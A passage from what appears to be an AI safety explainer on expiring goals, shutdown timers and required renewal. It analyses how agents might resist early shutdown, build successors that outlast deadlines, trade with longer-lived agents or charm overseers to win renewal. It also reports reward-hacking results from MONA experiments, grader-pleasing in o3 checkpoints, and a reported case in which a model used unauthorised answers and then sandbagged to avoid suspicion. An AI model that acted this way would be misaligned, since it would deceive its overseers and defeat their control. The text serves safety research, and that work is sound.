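The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) compared successful agents in ten simulated environments and found that agents in larger environments generally had wider neural networks. The widest layers had 8 to 24 units in the three smallest environments, and 400 and 1,600 units in the two largest. Cohen and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. A closer test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains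 it, as the outside world contains the room.

The safety argument depends mostly on the sealed room. The time limit only ensures that episodes end. Without the room, an agent could use the outside world to raise its reward before the episode was over. Cohen and colleagues make this point about a variant that scores well when it helps the operator predict events. Outside the room, it would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better predictor. An agent that browses the web, sends emails and runs code isn't in a sealed room, so the theorem doesn't cover it. That leaves only the laundry robot's more limited reason for restraint, that some kinds of power take too long to gain.

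Even in the room, BoMAI has a reason to influence the operator, because it gets more reward for a convincing answer than for a correct one that the operator doesn't recognise. It could also threaten to cause harm outside unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that this threat would hardly be credible, because the operator could defeat it by doing nothing after leaving the room.

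### When the human does nothing

Required renewal adds a protection that doesn't depend on the agent's incentives alone, because silence then means "stop".

*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which a human's ability to stop an agent makes the agent safe to run. The agent must obey an instruction to stop. It must also keep the human vigilant, meaning informed enough to give that instruction when it is needed. Finally, stopping must not cause net harm. If the agent's goals expire unless renewed, the agent will eventually stop even if the human isn't always vigilant. But it becomes more important that stopping is harmless, because the agent will stop whenever nobody renews its goals.

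The table compares the two defaults for an agent that obeys its controls.

| What goes wrong | With a stop button | With required renewal |
|---|---|---|
| The operator is absent or incapacitated | The agent runs until someone else stops it | The agent stops at the deadline unless another renewer steps in |
| The control breaks | A dead button leaves the agent running | A dead renewal channel stops the agent, but one stuck on "renew" leaves it running |
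| Nobody notices a fault | The agent keeps running | The agent runs until the deadline, and longer if someone renews it |
| People forget an instruction, or it goes out of date | The agent keeps following it | The instruction lapses unless someone renews it out of habit |
| Nobody acts, although the agent is doing good work | The agent continues | The agent stops needlessly |

Renewal helps most when the operator is unavailable. If an operator falls ill ten minutes into an hour-long period, the agent has at most fifty minutes left. With only a stop button, the agent could keep running until somebody else notices and presses it.

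A broken stop button may go unnoticed for months because nobody has needed to press it, whereas people will notice a broken renewal channel at the next deadline, when the goal expires. The dangerous failure is a script or faulty switch that keeps renewing the goal without a human decision.

A deadline helps less when the agent has a fault that nobody has noticed, because the renewer has no particular reason to refuse. It still gives someone an occasion to look. If each review has an even chance of catching a fault that was present from the start of the period, the agent runs for an average of two periods before someone catches it. If the reviews never catch the fault, renewal doesn't protect against it.

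Old instructions are a simpler case. Suppose someone tells an agent in March to place a weekly order with a supplier, and the project closes in May. If the agent has only a stop button, the orders continue until someone remembers to stop it, whereas monthly renewal would end them within a month of the last approval.

The harm from a needless stop depends on the work. A laundry robot would leave some shirts in a basket, but an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system might leave the records unusable. For work like the hospital transfer, the deadline has to fall at a safe stopping point, or the agent needs time to reach one.

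### Before the deadline

An agent has less reason to guard its off switch as its deadline approaches. A coffee robot that can earn 1 unit of reward per step could lose up to 600 units if it is shut down at the start of a 600-step shift, but at most 10 if it is shut down after step 590.

A shutdown timer can even reverse this incentive near the end. With only five attempts left, the coffee robot whose off switch fails one time in ten expects to lose 0.6, so it would gain if a person reliably switched it off.

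Schlatter and colleagues found, using a list of maths problems, that real models may not accept an early stop even when their task is short. Thorstad points out that the models had no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt their task.

Some definitions of safe shutdown miss this problem. The definition in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* requires only that an agent eventually shut down. The paper acknowledges that an agent can meet it while temporarily resisting shutdown or improperly influencing the decision to shut it down. For example, a laundry robot that locked the door for eight minutes and then switched itself off would meet the definition.

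The agent can also do harm before its goal expires. For example, ten minutes is long enough to delete a database. If the agent gains control of something important, it may use that control to pursue a badly written goal until the deadline, and people may not be able to undo the results.

Some of the harm an agent causes may appear only after its deadline, when it no longer affects the agent's score. Suppose a construction agent's goal ends after a year. The agent scores the same for a tower that stands for decades as for one that collapses the day after the deadline, if inspectors can't tell them apart before then. An agent could also keep influencing events after its deadline through successors or trades with longer-lived agents.

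Critics of the shutdown timer object that it hardly counts as corrigibility, because the agent takes no correction from anyone after it starts. If the operator realises after one minute that the laundry robot is folding the wrong family's clothes, the robot still has the same reasons to keep folding and to stop the operator from interfering. An advocate of the timer has conceded the point and now classifies it as "bounded optimisation", but still sees a use for it in sending agents on short tasks within a larger safety scheme.

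The objection holds under Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility. The timer gives the robot no reason to avoid deceiving its operator. The robot may repair its own off switch because it needs to be off at the deadline, but that gives it no reason to let the operator use the switch earlier. Thorstad sets aside deception and repair to concentrate on whether agents accept shutdown requests, but the timer doesn't ensure that the robot will accept them before the deadline.

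Requiring renewal lets a human decide only what happens after the deadline. To stop a robot before then, such as after one minute, the operator still needs a stop button and a robot that will let someone press it.

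## How an optimiser could act past its deadline

An agent with an expiring goal may have reasons to keep working after its deadline, or to leave behind something that does, even if the goal ends exactly when the designer intended. The agent can't be certain that the deadline has passed, and what it starts beforehand can continue long afterwards.

### Never quite sure

An optimiser can keep working because it doubts that its task is done. In Arbital's example, an enchanted broomstick floods a workshop while filling a cauldron before 1 p.m. Yudkowsky (2016), in *AI Alignment*, used the same task in a talk that introduced utility functions. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) explains that a broomstick 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full will use any spare resources to become surer, because the cauldron might leak or "full" might mean slightly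 above the brim.

A bucket that raises the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 0.0009 to the broomstick's expected score, and the next one might add 0.00009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so the broomstick keeps fetching water unless another action would raise its score more.

Making the broomstick certain that the cauldron is full would be a bad remedy, because no evidence can shift a probability of 1. The broomstick would stay certain even while the water ran out across the floor. Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, is to avoid probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 unless logic settles the matter. Arbital points out that an agent following this rule can face an endless series of plans, each more laborious than the last and each with a slightly higher expected score, so the broomstick works as hard as it can.

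The deadline should at least end the pouring at 1 p.m., but the broomstick can't be completely sure of the time either.

### When the clock may be wrong

Suppose a coffee robot's goal counts only the cups it serves before six, and the designer has not added a shutdown timer. The robot's clock reads 6:05, but the robot assigns a 0.1% probability to the clock being fast and the true time being before six. Another cup is worth 1 if it is served before six and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.001. Standing idle is worth 0, so the robot serves another cup.

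A small penalty for acting can stop the robot. If the designer subtracts 0.01 for each cup, whatever the time, another cup has an expected utility of 0.001 − 0.01 = −0.009, and the robot stops serving. But the penalty must still apply after the deadline. If it expires at six with the rest of the goal, it applies only when the cup also counts, so the expected utility is 0.001 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.00099 and the robot keeps serving.

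To stop the robot, the penalty for acting has to be larger than its doubt that the deadline has passed multiplied by what it could gain. A penalty of 0.01 is enough for one cup, but not for an action that would be worth 20 cups if the clock were fast, because 0.001 × 20 is 0.02. Without a penalty the robot would never stop, but even a small one can eventually be enough because doubt tends to shrink as the evening goes on. A penalty of 0.0001 wouldn't stop the robot at 6:05, but it would at 6:09 if the robot's doubt halved every minute.

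With a shutdown timer, doubt about the time has the opposite effect. The robot will accept at most a 1 in 60,000 chance of the penalty in exchange for one more step of work. If it assigns a 0.1% chance to its clock being slow and the penalty being about to apply, it will therefore switch off early and make less coffee.

An agent that has lost track of time may also start to act for the benefit of later periods, even if it still cares only about the present one. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 unit of reward now and takes 10 from the agent at every step after step 1,000. An agent that cares only about its present step presses the button if it knows that it is at step 5. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past step 1,000, it leaves the button alone, because the expected loss at its present step is greater than 1.

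One possible fix is to have the agent plan with only its most probable model of the world, as Cohen and colleagues' BoMAI does. A coffee robot that is 99.9% sure it is past six would then act as if it were certain. As a commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* pointed out, this fails when that model is wrong. It is also dangerous in other situations, because a robot that ignores every 0.1% chance will ignore a 0.1% chance that a child is standing behind it.

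Critics of the shutdown timer have raised the possibility that an agent might give some tiny probability to improving its past score, perhaps by building a time machine, and keep trying after the deadline. The timer's advocate has two replies. The first is that the robot could gain at most 600 by changing what happened during its shift, which is far less than the penalty for being on. The second is that the usual reinforcement-learning algorithms, which train an agent by rewarding it, treat past rewards as fixed. The first reply doesn't apply to a robot whose goal merely expires, because that robot gets no penalty for being on.

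### Settling for good enough

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan above a threshold, as the broomstick does under Arbital's 95% rule. If standing idle at 6:05 meets the threshold, the robot no longer has to serve another cup just because it has a 0.1% doubt about the clock.

The threshold has to apply to the expected score, because limiting the score itself isn't enough. Arbital's *Mild optimization* explains this with an AI whose job is to paint one car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink, so a second pink car adds nothing. But a plan with a 0.9999 probability of producing a pink car ranks above one with a 0.999 probability, and painting everything in reach might raise the probability slightly more.

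A threshold of 0.95 allows the agent to stop but does not require it to, because a plan with a 0.99999999 probability of success also meets the threshold. Arbital acknowledges that the broomstick could still flood the workshop under this rule, or destroy the world after 1 p.m., because the rule does not forbid needless effort or side effects.

A satisficer might also turn itself into an optimiser. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that this is often the easy way for a self-improving agent to reach its threshold, because an optimiser with the same goal can expect to score at least as well. In the discussion, a reader gave an example where it is the only way. An agent on a game show wants an expected score of at least 9 paperclips. If it loses a coin toss, it gets 8. If it wins, it can take 9 or turn that down and get 10. A satisficer would take the 9, so its expected score before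 the toss is only 8.5. If it rewrites itself as an optimiser before the toss, it will choose the 10 if it wins, which raises its expected score to 9.

As other readers objected, an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change, but it has no reason to avoid changing either. The post's author also conceded that the dispute is partly about terminology. An agent that gains nothing from a tenth paperclip wouldn't rewrite itself to get one, but it is really an optimiser with a capped utility function, and the pink-car problem applies to it.

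The designer could add a tie-breaker, such as using as little energy as possible. The timer's advocate suggested something like this for an agent that has already reached its maximum score. On its own, the tie-breaker would rarely apply, because even a 0.1% doubt about the clock keeps serving coffee and standing idle from scoring exactly the same. It would have more effect when combined with a threshold, because the robot would then choose the plan that uses the least energy among all those that are good enough. After six, that plan is probably to do nothing. However, Arbital warns that an agent that tries as hard as possible to minimise anything may find bizarre ways of doing it.

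A quantilizer, an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, chooses at random from a top fraction of the outcomes that could come about anyway, such as the best 1%, rather than picking the single best plan. With that 1% cutoff, a disastrous outcome can become at most a hundred times likelier, so a one-in-a-million chance could rise to no more than 1 in 10,000. Unlike a satisficer, a quantilizer is not indifferent to rewriting itself as an optimiser or building one. But very good results may also be rare under ordinary behaviour, and the quantilizer will then tend to fall short of them.

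*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes more recent work in which an agent aims to make the expected value of some variable equal to a target. A broomstick aiming for a success probability of exactly 0.95 would gain nothing by raising it to 0.99999999, because it would then miss the target. But an equality doesn't by itself rule out hitting the target by drastic means.

Soares raises a problem that none of these rules solves. A system with a limited overall goal may contain parts that optimise something else, such as memory efficiency. If one of these parts has no threshold and no deadline, the limits on the main goal may not matter much.

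### Making sure of its own shutdown

The shutdown timer gives the robot a reason not to work late, but the penalty of 60,000 for being on also gives it a reason to make quite sure it will be off.

A critic of the timer argued that if the agent expects to be unsure whether the day has ended, or whether it has really shut down, it has a strong incentive to keep some control over the world afterwards. Something it left behind could complete the shutdown if the agent's own attempt had failed. The designer would have to define shutdown in a way that excluded every such arrangement, while a capable agent searched for one that the definition had missed.

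The timer's advocate answered that the proof assumes some policy shuts the agent down with certainty. An agent with such a policy needs no insurance against failing to shut down. The advocate admitted that real machines fail, for example when cosmic rays corrupt their memory, but thought that a small risk of failure would not make it worth building a successor to remove it. This answer assumes that the designer doesn't demand more certainty than the off switch can provide.

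The numbers depend heavily on how severe the penalty is. For the 600-step coffee shift, the table shows the most work the robot would sacrifice to be certain of shutting down. The penalty is *C* times the possible gain from the whole shift.

| Chance of staying on that the robot can't remove by trying again | Work it would give up if *C* is 100 | Work it would give up if *C* is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
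| 1 in 100 | The whole shift | The whole shift |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60 cups | The whole shift |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.06 cups | 6 cups |

If the off switch fails once in 1,000 times, the advocate's condition allows any *C* up to 1,000. At that limit the expected penalty is 600, as much as the entire shift is worth, so the robot would give up a great deal for insurance. To keep this incentive small, a designer has to set *C* well below the limit and accept a weaker guarantee that the robot will be off.

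The critic also objected that if the agent has almost certainly finished its task and has half a day left, building a successor takes no time away from anything useful, so even a gain of 0.06 cups is worth having. The broomstick was in the same situation, and the same fixes apply. A lasting penalty for effort would outweigh very small gains, and a satisficer could accept a 99% chance of being off and stop there. The critic thought that a satisficer with a shutdown timer might even have a reason not to turn itself into an unlimited optimiser, which would be harder to shut down reliably.

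People can also reduce the incentive by maintaining a cutoff outside the agent. If a timer on the power supply is almost certain to shut the robot off, the robot has little to insure against. Some kinds of insurance are also harmless, such as asking a caretaker to check that the robot is off.

A robot whose goal expires without a penalty has no reason to arrange its own shutdown, because it loses nothing by staying on.

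### Successors without deadlines

In the Disney film, Mickey tries to destroy the broomstick, and soon more brooms are carrying water. Switching off the original achieves little once it has made others. *The subagent problem is really hard* treats this as a general weakness of limits on what an AI may do. An agent with limited computing time can build another agent without that restriction, if building it fits within the limit. An agent that wants to shut itself down has no built-in reason to want its successors to shut down too.

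An agent with a deadline won't necessarily build successors. Suppose the coffee robot has 600 steps left before six. Starting a helper takes 20 steps, in which the robot could have served 20 cups itself. The helper would serve 100 cups before the deadline, so the robot gains 80. With 10 steps left, it couldn't finish starting the helper. The incentive to build successors for help with the task therefore disappears as the deadline approaches.

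If the robot does start a helper, it won't give the helper a deadline. Adding one might take a single step, in which the robot could have made one more cup, and the benefit would come entirely after six, when nothing counts toward the robot's goal. The designer could reverse this by having every new agent start with a deadline, so that the robot would have to use a step to remove it.

Doubt about the clock gives the robot a more direct reason to want a helper that outlasts it. If there is a 0.1% chance that the clock is fast, a helper that would serve 1,000 more cups in that case adds one cup to the robot's expected total. Under a shutdown timer, the robot could switch itself off to avoid the penalty and still get this small expected gain. Soares describes the same possibility for an agent with a suspend button. The agent could technically be suspended while a second agent it had built kept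 filling the cauldron, in case the first agent was wrong about whether anyone had pressed the button.

Building a successor is also risky for the agent. Salib (2023), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to, because an improved version would threaten the original much as a smarter-than-human AI would threaten people. That risk should make an agent with an open-ended goal cautious about building a successor. It protects people less when the agent's goal is about to expire, because the agent loses nothing if its successor turns against that goal after the deadline.

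An agent can make a perfect copy of itself by copying its parameters, the numbers set during training, and the copy will have the same goal. Making an equally capable successor with a different goal would probably require training, which takes effort and is easier for people to notice. Both facts are somewhat reassuring, but each has an exception. A copy inherits the deadline only if the goal names a fixed time. If the goal lasts "600 steps from when you start", each copy begins a new count. An agent may also be able to avoid training a successor by giving instructions to a model that somebody else has already trained.

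The obvious fix is to apply the penalty until every successor is off too, which requires the designer to define a successor. *The subagent problem is really hard* lists some hard cases, including a corporation, a thousand pieces of code that occasionally exchange messages, an employee, and an idea that spreads through a population. The best definition in the post covers things that plan and react to events, but an agent could build something that avoided whatever behaviour the definition specified.

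Limiting the agent's total influence on the world avoids the need for a definition. The limit would keep any successors from having much effect, though the agent could still create them and leave them running. According to the post, this is progress but probably not robust, because successors left running could exploit a gap in the measure of influence.

### Trading with longer-lived agents

An agent may also do things with long-lasting effects in exchange for help with its short-term goal. The case that prompted this concern involves the laundry robot, whose goal lasts ten minutes. Another agent, which has plans for next year, offers to help it fold shirts if it starts a new agent that will gather resources over the coming months and hand them to the helper. The robot has reason to accept because the help gets more shirts folded, even though it doesn't care about the resources.

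Suppose the robot can fold one shirt a minute and needs two minutes to do what the other agent wants. If the other agent's help is worth five extra shirts, the robot ends up with 13 instead of 10. It would refuse only if the help were worth less than the two shirts it would give up.

Such a deal requires a partner that values the distant future and can deliver something useful before the deadline. The deal must also be one the robot will keep. Once the ten minutes are over, the robot gains nothing by honouring a promise, so a sensible partner won't give anything in return for one. It will want the robot to act first, or at least before the deadline. This rules out some trades, but not the one in the example, where the robot starts the new agent straight away.

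The timer's advocate accepted the objection and did not claim to have a fix. In this case the long-run behaviour comes from the task and its surroundings, which reward the robot for helping someone else's plans. A deadline removes only the extra reasons to seek power that an endless goal would create.

*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raises a similar concern about models that pursue things like reward or being deployed. It points out that many of these models would take few resources to satisfy, so people or other AIs trying to take power could easily win them over. The models might even respond to incentives from outsiders who had never broken into the project that runs them. An agent that wants ten more shirts folded is easy to satisfy too. Its operator could easily offer it more than a rival would, but would have to know about the rival's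 offer.

### Chains of short-lived agents

The partner could have a short deadline too. Several such agents could together pursue a goal that would be achieved only after all their deadlines had passed, if each passed something on to the next.

Shareholders who all plan to sell within a year may still support an investment that pays off in ten years, because they expect the next buyers to value it. Similarly, an agent with an hour to run might build up a store of computing power and, before the hour ends, trade it to an agent with a later deadline. The second agent would accept because it could trade with a third. For this to work, the agents' active periods have to overlap, the agents need something durable to trade, and each must expect another buyer. People can interrupt the chain by leaving gaps between the periods, or by removing, at each agent's deadline, whatever it has accumulated.

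Agents that never meet might also cooperate because they expect each other to make the same choice. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 unit of reward in its own episode, or run, and takes 10 from the agent in the next one. If every agent presses the button, each ends up with −9, and if none does, each gets 0. When the agents are nearly identical, each can reason that its predecessor probably made the same choice it is about to make. An agent that reasons this way, which theorists call superrationality, leaves the button alone and expects to be 9 better off. It does this even though it cares only about its own episode, where pressing would gain it 1 and couldn't change what its predecessor did.

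The harm in this example is that agents give up reward now to extend the chain. The post treats this as a model of deception, in which an AI behaves well during training in order to do something else later. It suggests a deliberately "dumb" decision rule as a fix. The agent would act as if its choice did not affect what its copies choose, try to cheat on any deal of this kind, and never build an agent that reasoned differently. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, comes close to this rule. But the post warns that an agent using it could often score higher by rewriting itself to accept such deals, and so might do it.

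Redwood Research (2026) expects ordinary training to discourage this kind of cooperation between episodes. A model that gives up some reward in the current episode to benefit other episodes scores lower, so training will push it to keep the reward. That is a good reply to the button example, but it doesn't cover the agents with overlapping periods. Each of them receives its reward within its own period, so training on that reward would encourage the trade.

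Agents can also cooperate when their developers mean to keep them apart, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found with the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Copying someone with longer plans

Even without a trading partner, a short task can have long-run aims built into it. Suppose a robot has ten minutes to do what the manager of a laundry would do, and its score depends on how closely it matches her. If she might use that time to sign a ten-year lease or start buying out a competitor, the robot has to do the same to score well. Its goal ends after ten minutes, but the actions that earn it the most reward serve her plans for the next decade. If she gathers money and influence to help with those plans, the robot will gather them too.

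This applies only when the task is to copy behaviour that serves a distant purpose. A robot that copies how a manager folds a shirt, for example, doesn't adopt her business strategy.

Some researchers see short-term imitation as a promising route to safe AI. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of an agent that cares only about copying a human well at the present step. It would never copy badly now to make copying easier later, for instance by handing the human a simple plan because people who follow simple plans are easier to predict. If the human takes only safe actions, an accurate copy does too. But the post notes that the agent might guess wrongly about what it is copying. For example, it could watch someone buy paperclips, conclude that humans acquire paperclips, and start turning everything into paperclips.

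A sceptic might reply that a far-sighted person is worth copying mainly because they are far-sighted. To predict which lease the manager would sign, the robot has to work out how the business might look in ten years. It needs the ability to plan that far ahead even if it doesn't care about the result, and a deadline on its goal won't remove that ability.

The designer can choose a different person for the robot to copy. A temporary worker who is in charge of the laundry for ten minutes and then hands it back would have little reason to sign a lease. A robot that imitated this worker would make much shorter plans, but it would be no use for running the business.

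## Whether training produces a goal that ends

The agents discussed so far pursue exactly the goals their designers wrote. Developers can't directly write a goal into today's AI models. Instead, they reward a model for some kinds of behaviour and let training adjust it, and the goal the model learns to pursue may differ from the reward. A model trained with a reward that stops at six o'clock could therefore learn a goal that continues after six.

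Solving the finite-horizon Bellman equation would avoid this problem, but an agent that reads text or sees camera images can encounter far too many states for this to be practical. Training instead lets the model try things and strengthens whatever tends to come before a high reward, so it corrects only the mistakes the model makes during training.

The shutdown timer's advocate warns that, unless something guarantees an optimal policy, training may produce a "mesa-optimiser", a model that itself searches for ways to achieve a learned goal. In situations unlike its training, such a model might optimise without any time limit. The advocate regards this as the main obstacle to using the timer in practice.

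### Different goals with the same score

Suppose developers train a coffee robot on thousands of 600-step shifts and reset the café after each one. A robot whose goal is to serve as many cups as possible by step 600 may behave just like one with the same goal but no deadline. A robot whose only goal is a high score from its trainers may behave the same way. Developers can't tell the three apart from their behavior in training, because the café never stays open past step 600. The difference could appear once the robot works in a café that stays open longer.

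*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes two models that did the right thing for the wrong reason. An agent rewarded for collecting a coin had learned to run to the right, and a pneumonia detector had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray. Similarly, a robot trained with a shutdown timer will learn to switch off, but if the trainers always dim the lights when the timer runs out, it may have learned to respond to the lights instead.

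According to *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, training constrains a model's motivations even less than its actions. The essay also presents this as an opportunity, because developers might be able to preserve a model's good motivations even while its training environment rewards greedy or harmful behaviour.

Developers can rule out some of the wrong goals by varying the training. They could tell the robot which period it is in, change the length of its shifts, and let some runs continue past the deadline with a penalty at every step until it switches off. A robot that kept serving would score badly. This still wouldn't show what the robot would do in a shift ten times longer than any it had experienced. A robot whose only goal was to please its trainers would also score well, because they penalise late work.

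### When credit crosses a renewal

Training algorithms usually credit each action with all the reward that follows it in the same run, sometimes discounting later rewards. If one run covers two periods with a renewal between them, rewards from the later period also reinforce whatever the model did to get its goal renewed.

Suppose a coffee robot works in the morning, and at noon the manager decides whether to renew it for the afternoon. If it serves coffee all morning, it earns 10 and has a 50% chance of renewal. If it spends part of the morning charming the manager, it earns only 8 but has a 90% chance of renewal. It earns another 10 in the afternoon if it is renewed, and nothing more if it isn't.

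| | Serves all morning | Charms the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the morning | 10 | 8 |
| Expected reward in the afternoon | 5 | 9 |
| Credit for the morning if it crosses the renewal | 15 | 17 |
| Credit for the morning if the trainer cuts it at noon | 10 | 8 |

Suppose the robot begins by choosing each option half the time, and the algorithm strengthens whichever option scores above the average. If the trainer lets credit cross the renewal, the average is 16 and charm scores 1 above it, so charm becomes more common. If the trainer instead cuts credit off at noon, the average is 9 and charm scores 1 below it, so charm becomes rarer, even though the robot and the manager are the same.

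Discounting the afternoon's reward doesn't reliably fix this. If a unit of afternoon reward counts as *d* units of morning reward, charm earns 8 + 9*d* and steady service earns 10 + 5*d*, so training favours charm whenever *d* is above 0.5. The robot can pick up the habit without understanding this. A more capable model might learn the goal of being renewed.

The timer's advocate endorsed pausing an agent for renewal, provided that the pause interrupts any "anticipatory gradient flows" from the agent after the pause to the agent before it. Training uses gradients to adjust a model's parameters and raise its score. In the example, the pause must prevent afternoon coffee from influencing how training adjusts the robot's morning behaviour.

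To block the leak, the trainer has to treat each period as a separate run, but stopping the run at noon may not be enough. Many algorithms estimate how much reward a situation will lead to and add that estimate to the reward so far. If the algorithm estimates that being renewed is worth 10 and adds this at noon, the leak returns in full, so the trainer must set the estimate at the deadline to zero.

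Choosing among trained models can also favor behavior that wins renewal, even when no gradient carries credit across the renewal. If a company trains twenty versions of the robot, each with credit cut off at noon, and then keeps the version that managers renew most often, it may still select the one that charms managers most.

Cutting credit can discourage useful habits as well as manipulative ones. Suppose the robot could clean the coffee machine before noon, making one fewer cup in the morning but three more in the afternoon. With credit cut at noon, cleaning earns 9 and not cleaning earns 10, so training discourages cleaning.

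### Replacing later reward with approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep some of the foresight. Their method, from Google DeepMind, is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its immediate reward plus the rewards it can expect later. MONA trains it to maximise, at each step,

immediate reward + approval,

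where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. In the café, an overseer who gave 2 for cleaning the machine and nothing for charming the manager would raise the score for cleaning to 11, so training would favour it again.

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score through a combination of steps its designers wouldn't want. They prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. An agent under ordinary training has an incentive to influence all of them.

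The researchers compared the two methods in three environments. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that was graded on those tests. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. Its code scored well on them but badly on a better set of tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code.

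In the loan environment, the model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more sceptically when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. Swapping the nationality labels greatly reduced its performance, which confirmed that its decisions depended on them. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and swapping the labels made little difference to its performance.

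The last environment was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the run when it detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera and then pushed both into the hole for extra reward. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended.

Both methods used the same rewards in each environment, so the results are good evidence that cutting credit can change what an agent learns, even if the overseer can't recognise the trick. But the two environments with language models lasted only two steps, the third was a toy environment, and none of the three included a renewal.

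Farquhar and colleagues also found that the problem could come back. In the loan environment, they replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model make the final decision. The model being trained learned to sway the frozen copy with its tone, so nationality affected the decisions again. The same could happen if a trainer rewarded the coffee robot for actually being renewed. Any bonus above 5 would make charm score higher, even if the calculation left out all the afternoon's coffee.

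MONA cuts credit after every step, whereas a renewal period may contain hundreds of steps. Cutting credit only at renewal still lets the agent learn multi-step tricks within the period. Farquhar and colleagues discuss an intermediate version that looks a fixed number of steps ahead. In the grid, looking further ahead tended to improve performance but made obstructing the camera more likely.

The horizon in that intermediate version moves forward with each step, so it wouldn't stop at a renewal. At step 599 of a 600-step period, an agent that looks ten steps ahead would learn from rewards in the next period. The trainer would have to shorten the horizon as the renewal approached.

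MONA also sacrifices some performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer probably wouldn't have approved that move, so MONA would have had trouble teaching it. Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring instead of MONA for the AI systems of early 2025, and suggested MONA for later systems whose tricks people might not detect.

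MONA doesn't prevent bad behaviour that needs only one step. For example, a model can write code that recognises the expected tests and returns the right answers, or flatter the overseer to gain approval. MONA also removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates, so a model that had already acquired a longer-term goal could still pursue it.

### Models that try to please the grader

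Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied whether reinforcement learning trains models to pursue the approval of their grader, the automated process that scores them. They call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intended, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

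The researchers therefore gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task in which they could keep an explicit promise or break it to get the work done.

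They applied this test to checkpoints, versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved partway through training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completing the task and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. In 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader on matters such as quotation marks also rose on average as training continued.

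None of these checkpoints had gone through safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find it. The two models were trained differently, so both results may be right.

A reward-seeking coffee robot would stop at its deadline as long as it believed the grader penalised late work. If it came to believe the grader actually rewarded finishing every order, it might carry on. When it stopped would then depend on its beliefs about the grader, which an operator's instruction to "stop at six" might not change. Højmark and colleagues warn that reward-seekers may also behave unpredictably when there is no grader, which may be the case for an agent still running after its period ends.

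Developers could adapt the same method to test a deadline. They would teach one copy of a model that the grader gives credit for work after six but the operator wants it to stop then, and teach another copy that the grader rewards stopping at six but the operator wants it to continue. If only the second copy stopped, the model would be following the grader rather than the operator.

### Aims that outlast the period

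A model may seek reward for its own sake or to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes to itself or gaining influence later. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish between these motives, because both make a model sensitive to what it thinks the grader wants. The difference matters a great deal for an expiring goal, because a model's aim can end at noon if it only wants a high score this morning, but not if it wants the score so that it will still be running next year.

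To tell them apart, a test has to offer a choice between a higher score in this period and influence in later ones. For example, the coffee robot could get one extra point now for an action that makes its renewal impossible. A robot whose goal covers only this morning's score would take the point, and one whose goal extends to the afternoon might refuse it. But a capable model might recognise the offer as a test and choose what it thinks the testers want to see. Højmark and colleagues met this problem when they stated the grader's preferences in a prompt, which is one reason they taught the beliefs through training instead.

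Behaviour outside such tests can be ambiguous. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It may have cared about what would happen to it after the task, or it may have treated a possible check as part of the grading.

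Redwood Research describes current models' misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like a drive to do well in training and evaluations. Its *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motivations that training may favour. A desire to be renewed could be another, particularly if developers keep the versions that people renew most often.

### Why varied training matters

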